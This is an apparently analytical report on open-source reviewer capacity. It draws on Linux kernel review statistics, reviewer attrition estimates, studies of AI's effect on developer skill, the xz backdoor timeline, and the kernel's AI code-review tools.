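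The evidence on commit rights also comes from before AI tools wrote a large share of the changes that projects receive. The Apache data ended in 2012, and the Node.js and Terraform data ended in October 2022. Promotion could now take longer if committers have less time to get to know newcomers, or if they want more evidence that newcomers understand the code they submit. It could also be quicker in projects with a severe shortage of reviewers.

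For planning, the chance of promotion may matter more than the wait. A project that promotes 2% of its newcomers needs about 500 of them to gain ten committers, and most would have to be contributing already for the project to gain all ten within a year. Even 500 may not be enough, since at both Node.js and Terraform each person's chance of promotion fell as the number of developers grew.

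## How much review the promoted people supply

Promoted reviewers can approve changes but don't have to review any particular number. The Linux kernel is the best place to see how much they review, because its history keeps Reviewed-by tags and its developers discuss changes on public mailing lists.

### Who gives the tags

*Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) reports that 54% of changes in version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, released in April 2026, carried a Reviewed-by tag. The share had been 50.2% in version 6.15, eleven months earlier. The 14 most active reviewers for 7.0 gave 2,025 tags, about a fifth of the total. Dmitry Baryshkov gave the most, with 197, or 1.9%.

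Fourteen people supply a fifth of the review, but the kernel combines many specialised areas, and review within a single area can depend on far fewer people.

One person's output can also change quickly. Charles Keepax gave 310 tags in version 6.19 but didn't make the top 14 in the next version, where 113 tags were enough for a place.

Reviewed-by tags leave out a lot of the work of reviewing. Krzysztof Kozlowski, posting as krzk, counted about 1,000 of these tags over roughly a year, from kernel version 6.7 to 6.12, or about 19 a week. Kozlowski added that reviewing takes a lot of time and many rounds, and that only some of it results in a tag. A reviewer who persuades a maintainer to reject a bad change gets no tag, because the kernel's history contains only accepted changes.

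### How networking measures reviewing

Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, counts emails instead. According to *More development statistics*, a post about the project, the aim is to draw attention to people who review patches, rather than those who only write code or "bombard" the list with trivial changes.

Kicinski ranks people by how much they review and also gives each a review score, which is roughly the number of patches they reviewed minus the number they posted. The full formula, from Kicinski (2024), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 6.8*, was

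score = 2*C* + 8*T* + 2(*M* − 1) − 4*P*

*P* is the number of patches a person posted, counting each new version separately. *M* is the number of messages they sent about other people's patches. *T* is the number of threads they reviewed, where a thread is one posting and its replies, and *C* is the number of change sets, where a change set is all the versions of one proposal. Someone who sends three messages about one posting earns 2 + 8 + 4 = 14 points. Someone who posts a single patch and then two corrected versions loses 12 points.

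The units are easy to misread. In 2022 Kicinski published totals for a whole release cycle, but since Kicinski (2023), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 6.4*, the figures have been weekly averages. These are the five people who reviewed the most change sets in both the February and April 2026 reports:

| | Change sets a week, 7.0 | Change sets a week, 7.1 | Messages a week, 7.0 | Messages a week, 7.1 |
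|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakub Kicinski | 27 | 48 | 69 | 112 |
| Simon Horman | 15 | 31 | 24 | 50 |
| Andrew Lunn | 14 | 13 | 28 | 34 |
| Paolo Abeni | 11 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Eric Dumazet | 6 | 10 | 12 | 21 |

The first set comes from Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, and the second from Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.1*. Kicinski's own lead is probably slightly overstated. Kicinski (2022), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 6.2*, asked readers to discount it slightly because it included many "process" emails.

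### Two people did most of the extra reviewing

Between the two reports, the total for the 15 busiest reviewers rose from about 105 change sets a week to 154, counting a change set once for each person who reviewed it. Kicinski and Horman supplied 37 of the extra 49 a week.

The 7.0 cycle included the winter holidays, which exaggerates the rise. But the pattern is much the same when measured from the cycle before it, covered by Kicinski (2025), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 6.19*. Kicinski and Horman, who already did the most reviewing, account for 30 of the 42 extra change sets a week since then.

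The networking area depends on few reviewers. In the year to 29 March 2026, 1,195 people commented on someone else's patches on netdev, the networking mailing list (netdev, 2026). The four busiest did about half of the top 50's reviewing. Kicinski reviewed roughly as many change sets as the people ranked 20th to 50th combined, who averaged about one a week each. Promoting another 30 people like them would add about as much reviewing as Kicinski does.

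Even with the extra effort, people from outside the author's company reviewed only 42.9% of changes in the 7.1 cycle, the lowest share Kicinski had recorded. The average for the year to March was 53%. The maintainers accepted only 1.6% more changes than in version 6.18, but the list received 21% more messages a day, and authors posted about 10% more versions of each proposal. Kicinski also counted 168 authors who had no accepted change yet or had their first accepted within the past three months, up from 109, and wrote that newcomers need much more help.

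The 42.9% figure excludes reviews by the author's colleagues and any reading the maintainer did without adding a tag, so it measures independent second opinions better than total review.

Publishing the statistics may have increased reviewing. The share of networking patches with a review tag rose from around 30% to 65% over the first few reports, according to *More development statistics*. Some of that increase could be people starting to send tags for reading they already did. The share was still 66% in the year to March 2026, so public credit seems to have had a lasting effect. It didn't prevent the fall in outside reviews in 7.1, however.

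### Companies that take more review than they give

Kicinski calls a company a net consumer if its staff post more than they review. The largest in each cycle were:

| | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest net consumer | Huawei (−71) | NXP (−112) |
| Second | Nokia (−59) | Microsoft (−68) |
| Third | Marvell (−56) | Alibaba (−59) |

Kicinski thought Nokia's position might be temporary, because the company was contributing one large feature, but described Huawei and Marvell as constantly negative. Meta and Red Hat gave the most review in both cycles. Andrew Lunn, whom Kicinski lists separately from any company, came third both times, ahead of Intel and Google.

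One employee can account for a company's whole contribution to review. Kicinski, who works for Meta, had a personal score of 769 in 7.1, while the whole company's was 556, so the rest of Meta's staff seem to have been net consumers of review. In April 2023 the chip company Corigine ranked second for reviewing, with the same number of threads and messages as Simon Horman, which suggests that Horman did all of its reviewing. By January 2024 Corigine had dropped out of the leading companies, but Horman was still the second-busiest reviewer.

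The scores can be unfair to people who mainly work elsewhere in the kernel. Jeff Layton, another Meta developer, copied patches for the network file system NFS to the networking list and had the lowest personal score in version 7.1. The score did not count any reviewing he did for the file system developers. Bootlin, an engineering company, was a net consumer on the networking list in the year to March, but its engineers reviewed or merged 137 other people's patches across the kernel in version 7.1 and contributed 116 of their own.

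People also lose points for each new version of a patch they submit. Kicinski acknowledged that some of the most negative scores in 7.1 belonged to people struggling to get new drivers past the networking list's AI reviewers.

These flaws matter more now that the scores have consequences. Kicinski relies on a tool that sorts incoming patches by how ready they seem, and a negative company score can delay a review by up to two days. This penalty is mild and gives managers a reason to let staff spend time reviewing, but it could also encourage hasty comments. Under the 2024 formula, one short remark on a new posting earns ten points, more than enough to offset posting two patches.

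### How much can one person review?

The busiest kernel reviewers handle roughly 20 to 50 changes a week. Kozlowski's credits average 19 a week. LWN found that Horman reviewed just over four networking patches a day in the 6.15 cycle, or about 30 a week. Kicinski averaged 30 change sets a week over the year to March 2026 and 48 in the 7.1 cycle. The Chromium owner who did more than 500 reviews a quarter, or about 40 a week, also falls within this range. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since a change set may contain one patch or a dozen, but the rates are strikingly similar for such different projects.

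Most trusted reviewers do far less. In the 7.1 cycle, the four Bootlin engineers who maintained areas of the kernel or had commit rights each merged 12 to 51 outside patches, or about one to six a week.

These counts don't measure time. At half an hour per change set, 48 a week takes 24 hours, and at an hour each it is more than a full-time job. Kicinski's pace in 7.1 doesn't look sustainable. Kicinski wrote that the extra work created by AI tools and plausible but incorrect patches from newcomers was "pushing us beyond our limits", and that maintainers were spending around half their time trying to disprove the findings of AI reviewers. The yearly average of 30 a week is a safer guide to what an exceptional reviewer can keep up.

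Large changes need more review per patch than small ones. In the year to March 2026, authors posted an average of 1.48 versions of a single patch before it was accepted, but 2.41 versions of a patch series, according to netdev. This is partly because a bug in any patch usually means reposting the whole series. A reviewer who reads every version in full would read about 24 patches for a series of ten, compared with 15 if the ten had arrived separately.

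A tired reviewer may only skim the third version of a long series, and the resulting tag looks the same as one given after a careful reading. The mailing list statistics don't measure how often this happens, but they do show that the temptation to skim is growing. Between versions 6.19 and 7.0, the average number of versions per series rose from 1.96 to 2.24, while single patches needed slightly fewer. Kicinski attributed the longer process to AI reviewers, which commented on every submission for the first time in that cycle and caught more problems.

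Changes that people reviewed also went through more versions on average than changes nobody tagged (1.92 compared with 1.49). Reviewers probably caused some of the extra versions by finding faults, but they may also choose to review more difficult changes.

### Lorenzo Stoakes cuts back

In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, a principal software engineer at the chip designer Arm, gave up much of his reviewing of the Linux kernel's memory management, the code that shares out a computer's memory among programs. He told the kernel mailing list that because of the number of AI-generated patch series, he no longer had the "bandwidth" to review patches outside the areas he maintained, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

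Stoakes told The Register, a technology news site, that AI was part of the reason. He said he used to see AI-written work once a week, then daily, and that it had since become "half of what I see in review". Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes a stronger version, "pretty much half of what I see, if not more", and cites both a shortage of people and the volume of submissions. Stoakes also complained that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much", and expected it to get worse.

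Stoakes's figure of half is his own impression, and the kernel's records can't confirm it. Only 31 of the 14,251 changes in version 7.0 had an Assisted-by tag, which authors are supposed to add when they use an AI coding tool, but Corbet noted that many leave it out. Stoakes was also describing submitted changes, many of which may never have been accepted.

TechPowerUp's headline, *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*, is misleading because Stoakes remained a maintainer. He gave up several reviewer roles, according to Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* (2026). Designated reviewers are copied on changes, so leaving those roles is a direct way to get less email.

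This kind of loss barely shows in a count of trusted reviewers. Stoakes still has authority over his own areas, so his decision wouldn't shorten a list of maintainers. But authors in the rest of memory management lost an experienced reviewer, including those who wrote every line themselves. Stoakes couldn't stop reviewing only the AI-written changes, partly because he would first have to identify them.

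The pressure may ease. In the same week, Linus Torvalds passed on a report that developers of BPF, a system for running small programs safely inside the kernel, were now fixing bugs faster than new ones were reported. Torvalds thought the situation might be starting to improve, but that most other areas hadn't reached that point. Even if it improves, people who have cut back may not want to return to their old workload.

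### How many reviewers stop each year?

Many kernel reviewers stay for a long time. Of the 1,195 people who commented on networking patches in the year to March 2026, 47% had their first change accepted more than ten years earlier, compared with 24% of the people who posted patches. Newcomers, meaning people who had no accepted change or had their first within the past two years, made up only 20% of the reviewers, compared with 45% of the patch authors.

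These figures leave out everyone who stopped reviewing, so they can't give an attrition rate. Following a group of reviewers over time comes closer to measuring it. The next table lists the ten people who sent the most review messages between October and mid-December 2022, according to Kicinski, and compares their weekly averages from that period with their averages in the netdev figures for the year to March 2026.

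| | Messages a week, late 2022 | Messages a week, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jakub Kicinski | 56 | 74 |
| Andrew Lunn | 31 | 39 |
| Leon Romanovsky | 25 | 3 |
| Vladimir Oltean | 19 | 8 |
| Eric Dumazet | 15 | 14 |
| Jiri Pirko | 14 | 3 |
| Krzysztof Kozlowski | 12 | 9 |
| Russell King | 11 | 13 |
| Paolo Abeni | 11 | 21 |
| Florian Fainelli | 8 | 4 |

All ten were still among the 50 busiest reviewers, but Romanovsky, Oltean, Pirko and Fainelli had cut their reviewing by about half or more. If a cut that large counts as leaving, six of the ten remained after about 2.9 years, which gives an annual attrition rate of 1 − 0.6^(1/2.9), or 16%.

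The same calculation gives a lower rate, 11% a year, for the 12 busiest reviewers in spring 2023. About two and a half years later, three of them had cut back by at least half.

Both groups are tiny, and they could overstate or understate attrition. Choosing the busiest reviewers over about ten weeks will catch some in an unusually active spell, so part of the later decline would have happened anyway. Counting someone who still does some reviewing as a complete loss also makes attrition look too high. But the busiest reviewers are probably more committed than most, and many have employers who pay them to review, so ordinary reviewers may leave more often. Most of the period studied also came before the surge in AI-written patches that led Stoakes to cut back.

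A reasonable assumption is that an established project loses 10% of its trusted reviewers a year, with 5% and 20% as the low and high cases. At 10%, a project with 20 trusted reviewers has to promote two people a year to keep the same number. If one of the people who leave reviews as much as Kicinski or Horman, two typical replacements won't come close to restoring the lost review hours.

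## Whether a record of contributions still shows who can be trusted

Projects mostly replace the reviewers they lose with existing contributors, and they judge who is ready by each person's record. Apache, Chromium and the kernel require different records but draw the same conclusions from them. A good change used to take hours of studying the code, so someone who had written many probably had skill, understood that part of the project and cared enough to stay. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes making such changes as the usual way contributors showed competence and commitment and gradually took on responsibility.

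Economists would call such a record a costly signal. It separates good candidates from bad ones only if bad candidates find it harder to produce. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 newcomers would make good reviewers, and that before AI tools, 60% of those 100 and 5% of the other 900 would have had ten changes accepted. That gives 60 good candidates and 45 others, so a person with ten accepted changes had a 57% chance of being a good reviewer. If AI tools raise the two rates to 80% and 40%, then 80 good candidates and 360 others have that record, and the chance falls to 18%. The project has more good candidates than before, but it has to find them among about four times as many people.

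### Skill, understanding and commitment

An experiment with 54 computer science students shows how AI can hide differences in skill. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave the students a quiz on web programming, then had them build a variation on tic-tac-toe. Some used an AI agent that edited their code. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Chatbot users who had done better on the quiz built more accurate games, but nearly all the agent users did well, and their quiz scores did not predict how accurate their games were.

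Stronger students still understood their own code better, whichever tool they used, but a reviewer looking only at the finished game couldn't have seen the difference. Skill may still show in changes to a browser or an operating system, most of which are much harder than making a small game. But agents newer than the one in this study can handle much harder tasks.

A finished change is also weaker evidence that its author understands it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with a task similar to code review. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chat. For a third program, they read only the description. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

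| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time per fault found | 37 seconds | 60 seconds | 109 seconds |
| Wrongly marked as faults | 2.4% of marks | 3.4% of marks | 12.7% of marks |

People who had used AI knew their code better than a stranger would, but less well than if they had written it themselves. The gap was modest on average but larger for people who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially. A project can't tell from an accepted change how well its author knows the code.

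Records still have some value. A maintainer who accepts a change has judged that the work is good enough, and a contributor who returns for a year has at least shown persistence. Projects also still reject many changes. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, examined 294 popular repositories and found that in 2025 the share of one-time contributors' changes that projects merged was 18% lower than earlier trends predicted. They couldn't see who had used AI, so other causes may have contributed. Changes evidently still have to meet some standard to be accepted, though meeting it is now less likely to require an understanding of the code.

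### A newcomer who fell silent

In 2026, Jonathan Corbet, the kernel's documentation maintainer, described a case about a newcomer's commitment. The newcomer sent a large set of machine-generated patches to fill gaps in the memory-management documentation. A few reviewers asked sharp questions, but the newcomer still hadn't answered more than a week after the patches arrived.

Corbet wrote that in the past, someone who had produced that many pages would have cared enough to make at least some attempt to defend them. Kernel developers worry that people will submit code and then disappear, and Corbet sees part of the review process as an "are you serious?" test. He fears that people who submit large amounts of generated code won't be able or willing to fix it later.

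Contributors abandoned patches long before AI, so one newcomer's silence doesn't prove that commitment has fallen. But the case does show that a large contribution is no longer a reliable sign of commitment. Writing many pages of documentation once took weeks, so the author was unlikely to abandon them at the first question. Reviewers could still test the newcomer's commitment by asking questions, but they had to spend time reading first.

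### Do people who use AI learn to review?

In a reader comment on LWN (*No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*), excors (2025) predicted a long-term shortage of reviewers, because junior developers who "outsourced their understanding" to AI wouldn't learn enough to review code. Another reader, martinfick, replied that juniors who check an AI tool's output before submitting it are already practising review. On this view, AI could make reading code a more common skill than writing it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found practitioners making both arguments.

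The closest test of the worry is a randomised trial. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It covered the library's concepts, as well as reading code and finding errors, which are most of what a reviewer does. The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz.

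Scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of AI | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left the coding to the AI | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Relied on the AI more and more | 35% | 22 minutes |
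| Had the AI do the debugging | 24% | 31 minutes |

Participants who asked questions afterwards took less than five minutes longer than those who delegated fully, and scored more than twice as high. But participants chose how to work, so the curious ones may have learned more anyway, and some groups had only a handful of people.

Less evidence supports the reply that AI lets more people understand code by explaining it. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance made no significant difference to how well people understood code, although reaction times suggested that it increased their mental workload. *LACY* (2026) cites evidence that AI tools help developers who already know a codebase more than they help newcomers.

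Longer-term evidence is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, and looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users who showed more of these signs tended to improve slightly more slowly. Among recent entrants who had qualified for a major contest that bans AI, those who had shifted more towards this pattern tended to have higher team scores, though the result was only borderline significant. Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to avoid practice and others use it to practise better, and that the contest's qualifying rounds select the second group.

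AI seems to bring in more contributors. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), which examined 1,356 repositories, found that projects generally gained contributors after adopting AI tools, although AI use was concentrated in small, less mature projects. In *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip* (2026), one new contributor, dparkmit, a former product manager, describes returning to coding with AI after a stroke left him partly paralysed and with a severe speech disability. He showed the kind of judgement a project wants in a reviewer when he found a fault in an AI project called Dify, rejected the obvious fix because it would have broken the software for existing users, and wrote a safer one that a maintainer merged within a day.

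None of these studies followed AI users until they became reviewers, so the question remains open. For now, the worry seems justified for people who rely on AI instead of understanding the work themselves, but not for people who question what it gives them, though both groups can build the same record of contributions.

### The xz backdoor

Even before AI tools were good enough to write such a record, somebody used one to deceive a project. xz is a compression program whose library, liblzma, is part of most Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. The project's public mailing list and Git history preserve most of what happened:

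| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | An account named "Jia Tan" sends a first, harmless patch to the mailing list |
| February 2022 | Collin merges a first change by Jia Tan |
| April–June 2022 | Two other accounts complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over control |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin calls Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan is by now merging changes directly |
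| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release, version 5.4.2, for the first time |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds a hidden backdoor and publishes it in version 5.6.0 |
| 9 March 2024 | Version 5.6.1 follows, also with the backdoor |
| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, makes the discovery public |

The backdoor could have let its creator run commands on computers whose remote login service loaded liblzma, as it did on some versions of Linux. Freund noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. By then the bad versions had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable editions that most servers run.

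Jia Tan built a good record through more than two years of useful contributions, despite having bad intentions. The two complaining accounts were probably part of the scheme. They had no authority, but they only had to persuade Collin, who had written openly about his limited time and long-term mental health problems.

An Apache-style vote would have required at least three members to support the promotion, and the accounts that complained wouldn't have had a vote. The promotion might still have passed, because Jia Tan had been patient, polite and willing to do dull chores for 14 months, which is much of what Apache committees look for. Apache would also have required three votes for each release. The build script that activated the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the repository, and a careful voter might have noticed the difference. But such archives often include generated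 files that the repository lacks, so the difference alone wouldn't have looked suspicious.

Chromium would have required three committers to know Jia Tan well enough to vouch for them, and someone other than Jia Tan, normally an owner of the directory, to approve the files that contained the backdoor. Jia Tan had disguised these files as compressed test data, which nobody can review by reading. An owner could have refused to approve the files unless they came with a script showing how to recreate them.

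Jia Tan had already written code and was known on the mailing list, so an entry in the kernel's MAINTAINERS file would have added little by itself. People higher up the chain of trust protect the kernel, since they would still have had to accept the changes.

All these checks need a second trusted person with spare time, and xz didn't have one. Collin promoted Jia Tan because the project was short of help.

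### Promoting faster or checking longer

A project that receives more AI-written changes than it can review has a good reason to promote people sooner. An attacker can use that real shortage of reviewers to argue convincingly for promotion. The accounts that pressed Collin likewise argued that work was piling up and the project needed a new maintainer.

Longer probation takes a lot of review time away from a project and only delays a patient attacker. Jia Tan waited 14 months for direct commit access, longer than the five months to a year that successful contributors typically wait, and another 14 months before using it to plant the backdoor. Suppose a project that promotes ten people a year adds a year to the wait. It promotes almost nobody in the first year and ends that year ten reviewers short. If each would have reviewed for 2 hours a week, the project loses 20 hours of review a week,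 enough for 40 half-hour approvals. Some of the delayed candidates will also lose interest and leave.

AI may also make the attack easier. Whoever controlled Jia Tan had to produce plausible work for years, and an AI agent could now do much of that for several accounts at once. One Reddit user whose comment Afroz and colleagues collected warned that people were already trying to "build up realistic looking GitHub profiles" for such attacks, but gave no evidence.

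Limiting what one person can do protects against this threat better than making everyone wait. A project can let new reviewers approve changes early on, but require a second approval and leave releases to someone else. This takes extra review time, but it doesn't depend on guessing a stranger's motives. It does nothing about a well-meaning reviewer who can't recognise bad code, so projects still need evidence of ability.

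### What reviewers now look for

Reviewers say they care less about a person's history than about how the person behaves in the current discussion. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. They asked which signals make an AI-written change from a newcomer credible, and counted the respondents who rated each one highly or extremely influential:

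| Signal | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Professional response to first feedback | 82.4% |
| Testing evidence beyond "it works for me" | 81.2% |
| Appropriate scope | 77.8% |
| Active GitHub profile | 23.4% |
| Stated intention to contribute more or become a maintainer | 21.3% |

In a survey, 55.6% of respondents said they would ask for a demonstration of understanding before reviewing a newcomer's work if they suspected that it was AI-written and that the newcomer did not intend to stay. The survey was about whether to review a change. Choosing a reviewer calls for more evidence, but the same signals could help with both decisions.

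During a 2025 discussion of AI in kernel development, Al Viro, a long-standing kernel developer, said that every patch needs somebody "able to handle active questioning" about it. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that another developer, David Hildenbrand, worried that contributors would pass his questions to the tool that wrote the patch. That has since happened elsewhere. In a comment on Corbet's post about the silent newcomer, one maintainer described asking whether the code being changed was even in the package and receiving the kind of effusive apology that chatbots write.

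A live conversation is harder to fake. A maintainer could show the candidate an old change with a known fault and ask for a review on the spot, much as Chromium's owners discuss shadow reviews in person. The candidate would have to perform without AI, as people do in the contests in Yao's study. But a spoken test would shut out dparkmit, who contributes in writing because his disability makes speaking difficult. A project would need another format for people like him, such as a timed written exchange, which is easier to cheat in.

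A history of reviewing other people's changes is more relevant than a history of writing them, and it was already associated with promotion at Node.js and Terraform. But it is also easy to imitate, because a candidate can ask an AI tool to review a change and post its findings under their own name. Ted Ts'o credits reviewers who find bugs, but that credit no longer guarantees that the person found them. A candidate would give better evidence by explaining why an AI tool's warning is wrong, or why a correct change doesn't belong in the project, and defending that view when someone disagrees.

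The kernel and Chromium already give weight to knowing who someone is, which also makes it harder for a banned person to return. But an attacker can invent an identity, as probably happened in the xz case, or pay a real person. Knowing who someone is also doesn't show how skilled they are. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) points out that maintainers can now infer less about how a change was made from knowing who sent it, because trusted contributors use AI too.

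In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of HashiCorp, released Vouch, a tool that keeps a public list of the people a project trusts. A project can block or automatically close contributions from anyone who isn't on the list, and can "denounce" people to keep them out. *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), the tool's documentation, argues that the effort of making a change used to filter out most unqualified people and that AI has removed this barrier. Vouch controls who may contribute at all, so it adds a step before the usual promotion process.

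Vouch attracted about 3,000 stars on GitHub in its first 11 days. The stars show interest, but at that point the documentation described the tool as experimental and listed only one user, Hashimoto's terminal program Ghostty. Other maintainers are divided about the idea. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 39% said they would be likely to base trust on verified identity or endorsement, while 67% would check that contributors understood their work.

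Vouch's riskiest feature is that projects can import each other's lists. A person whom one project trusts can then gain entry to many others without anyone there looking at their work. rosslazer, in *Show HN*, combined public Vouch lists into a reputation score for each person, gave popular projects more weight, and planned to let the score approve contributors automatically. An attacker would then need to win over only one overworked maintainer of a popular project, such as Collin, who would probably have vouched for Jia Tan in 2022.

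## What machine review adds to human capacity

AI tools can check changes as well as write them. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, so writing code faster doesn't by itself speed up development. Both work for Google, where Gushchin and his colleagues built an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel. The kernel is a good place to see what these tools add, because its developers publish figures on reviewing and argue about the tools in public.

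### How the kernel's AI reviewers work

Chris Mason, the Meta engineer who created the Btrfs file system, wrote the prompts on which the Linux kernel's two main AI reviewers are based. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Developer Chris Mason's New Initiative* describes the prompts as a repository of instructions that a large language model follows when reviewing kernel changes. One of the two reviewers is the networking maintainers' own bot. The maintainers' slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference (LPC, 2025) list AI review beside older automatic checks, such as compiling each change and testing it on real hardware.

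The other is Sashiko. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) announced in March that Sashiko was reviewing every change sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists. Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux, owns the project.

According to Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the tool's documentation, Sashiko gives the model the change itself and can add related past changes, whole files and other parts of the kernel's history. The model needs this context because a line that looks right on its own may break a rule set in another file. It then makes seven passes over the change, each looking for a different kind of problem:

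| Pass | What the model looks for |
|---|---|
| 1 | A flawed aim or design, or a break in the interface that other programs rely on |
| 2 | Differences between the code and the author's description of it |
| 3 | Logic errors, found by tracing how the code would run |
| 4 | Memory that the code never releases, releases twice or uses after release |
| 5 | Locking mistakes, which let two parts of the kernel interfere with each other |
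| 6 | Security holes |
| 7 | Incorrect control of hardware |

Three further passes merge duplicate concerns, drop those that don't hold up against the code, and estimate how serious the rest are. A last pass writes up the findings as an email with comments beside the relevant lines, as a human reviewer would. Anyone can look up what Sashiko's passes are meant to cover, whereas a Reviewed-by tag doesn't show which parts of a change the reviewer checked.

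Instructions for the model also need upkeep. In early 2026, the networking bot rarely used the kernel's documentation. In May, Kicinski began repairing neglected networking pages, hoping to give them to the AI reviewers (Kicinski, 2026, *updates for old and cobwebbed docs*).

### Who sees the comments

In the networking bot's first full cycle, maintainers tried to screen its reviews before authors acted on them. Sashiko publishes its reviews on a website immediately. Gushchin also planned to email them to subsystems that asked, and each could choose whether they went to the author, the maintainers, volunteers or the whole mailing list.

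Sashiko's reviews were published immediately, and Kicinski (2026) complained in *netdev development stats for 7.1* that contributors were reacting to them before any maintainer had looked at them, cluttering the list and often adopting incorrect advice. Screening the reviews first prevents this, but it takes up the maintainers' time that the tool is supposed to save.

Days after Sashiko's launch, Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory management, proposed requiring patch authors in that subsystem to respond to its feedback. Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers under Morton objected, according to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*. Morton's rule would shift some of the work of disproving wrong comments from maintainers to authors. But a maintainer would still have to judge the author's answer, and newcomers are the least able to tell a wrong comment from a right one.

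In July, during a later dispute over Sashiko, Linus Torvalds wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and called AI a useful tool (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). Kernel developers may therefore use AI reviewers, but each subsystem still has to decide how much to rely on them.

### How many bugs do they find?

Sashiko's developers tested it on 1,000 recently fixed kernel bugs. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, it found 53.6% of them. Gushchin wrote that better models and prompts had raised the rate from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. He doubted that any reviewer could reach 100%, because some faults, such as tricky build failures, are almost impossible to spot by reading.

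The developers tested Sashiko only on bugs that human reviewers had missed, so the human score had to be zero. The test can't show whether Sashiko is better than human review, though the documentation suggests on this basis that it "in some sense" already is. Suppose authors submit 5,000 bugs and human reviewers catch 4,000. If Sashiko finds 536 of the remaining 1,000, people have still caught 80% of the total, and nobody knows how many of their 4,000 Sashiko would have found. The test does show that adding machine review to human review can catch many more bugs, in this example 4,536 instead of 4,000.

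Estimates of false alarms are rougher. Sashiko's documentation gives a rate "well within" 20%, based on a limited number of manual checks, and describes most of the false alarms as borderline. In *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, Kicinski (2026) estimated by eye from internal graphs that about 13% of the networking bot's reviews were completely wrong or not worth reporting.

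Contributors were most frustrated that the bot found different faults each time. A model can generate endless possible problems and checks them in a somewhat random order, so an author who fixes everything in one review may get a fresh list for the next version. If a change contains four faults and each run finds half of those remaining, an average of half a fault will remain after three rounds of corrections. Mason reworked the bot to collect background material in advance and divide the work among several agents, which helped it cover more in one run, especially with large submissions.

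Different models also find different faults. In April, Satish Kharat asked which AI reviewer contributors should run on their own changes before posting them (Kharat (2026), in *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?*). Kicinski replied that running Sashiko on all three major models and merging the results would be ideal, but networking couldn't afford it. Google's copy of Sashiko used Gemini, while networking's used Anthropic's Claude.

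Merging two models' findings involves a trade-off. If each model independently finds half the faults, a project that keeps every finding catches 75% of the faults but also gets both models' false alarms. A project that keeps only the findings both models agree on gets far fewer false alarms but catches only 25% of the faults. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Networking deletions for 7.1* had met the same problem with a single model. The participant could easily make it more cautious or more adventurous, but doing so always had a downside, and a better model seemed to be the real answer.

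By August, Meta had given the Linux networking subsystem enough money and access to run several leading models on every change. In a message quoted in a thread on social.kernel.org, Kicinski thanked the company and said that this "eliminates some hallucinations", meaning problems the models invent. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported in October that the reviews used Meta's own models, but Kicinski doesn't say in the quoted message whose models they are.

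The arrangement makes the kernel depend on Google's and Meta's willingness to pay for machine review. If either company stopped, AI-written changes would keep arriving, but the machines that check them would shut down.

### Does machine review save human hours?

Version 7.0 was the first cycle in which an AI tool reviewed every networking submission. Kicinski thought it had helped on balance, because it caught many real faults, particularly in error-handling code. But the average number of versions per series rose from 1.96 to 2.24, so a person who reads every version in full has 14% more to read and saves time only if each reading becomes more than 12.5% shorter. Readings may well be shorter when the tool has already caught the careless mistakes.

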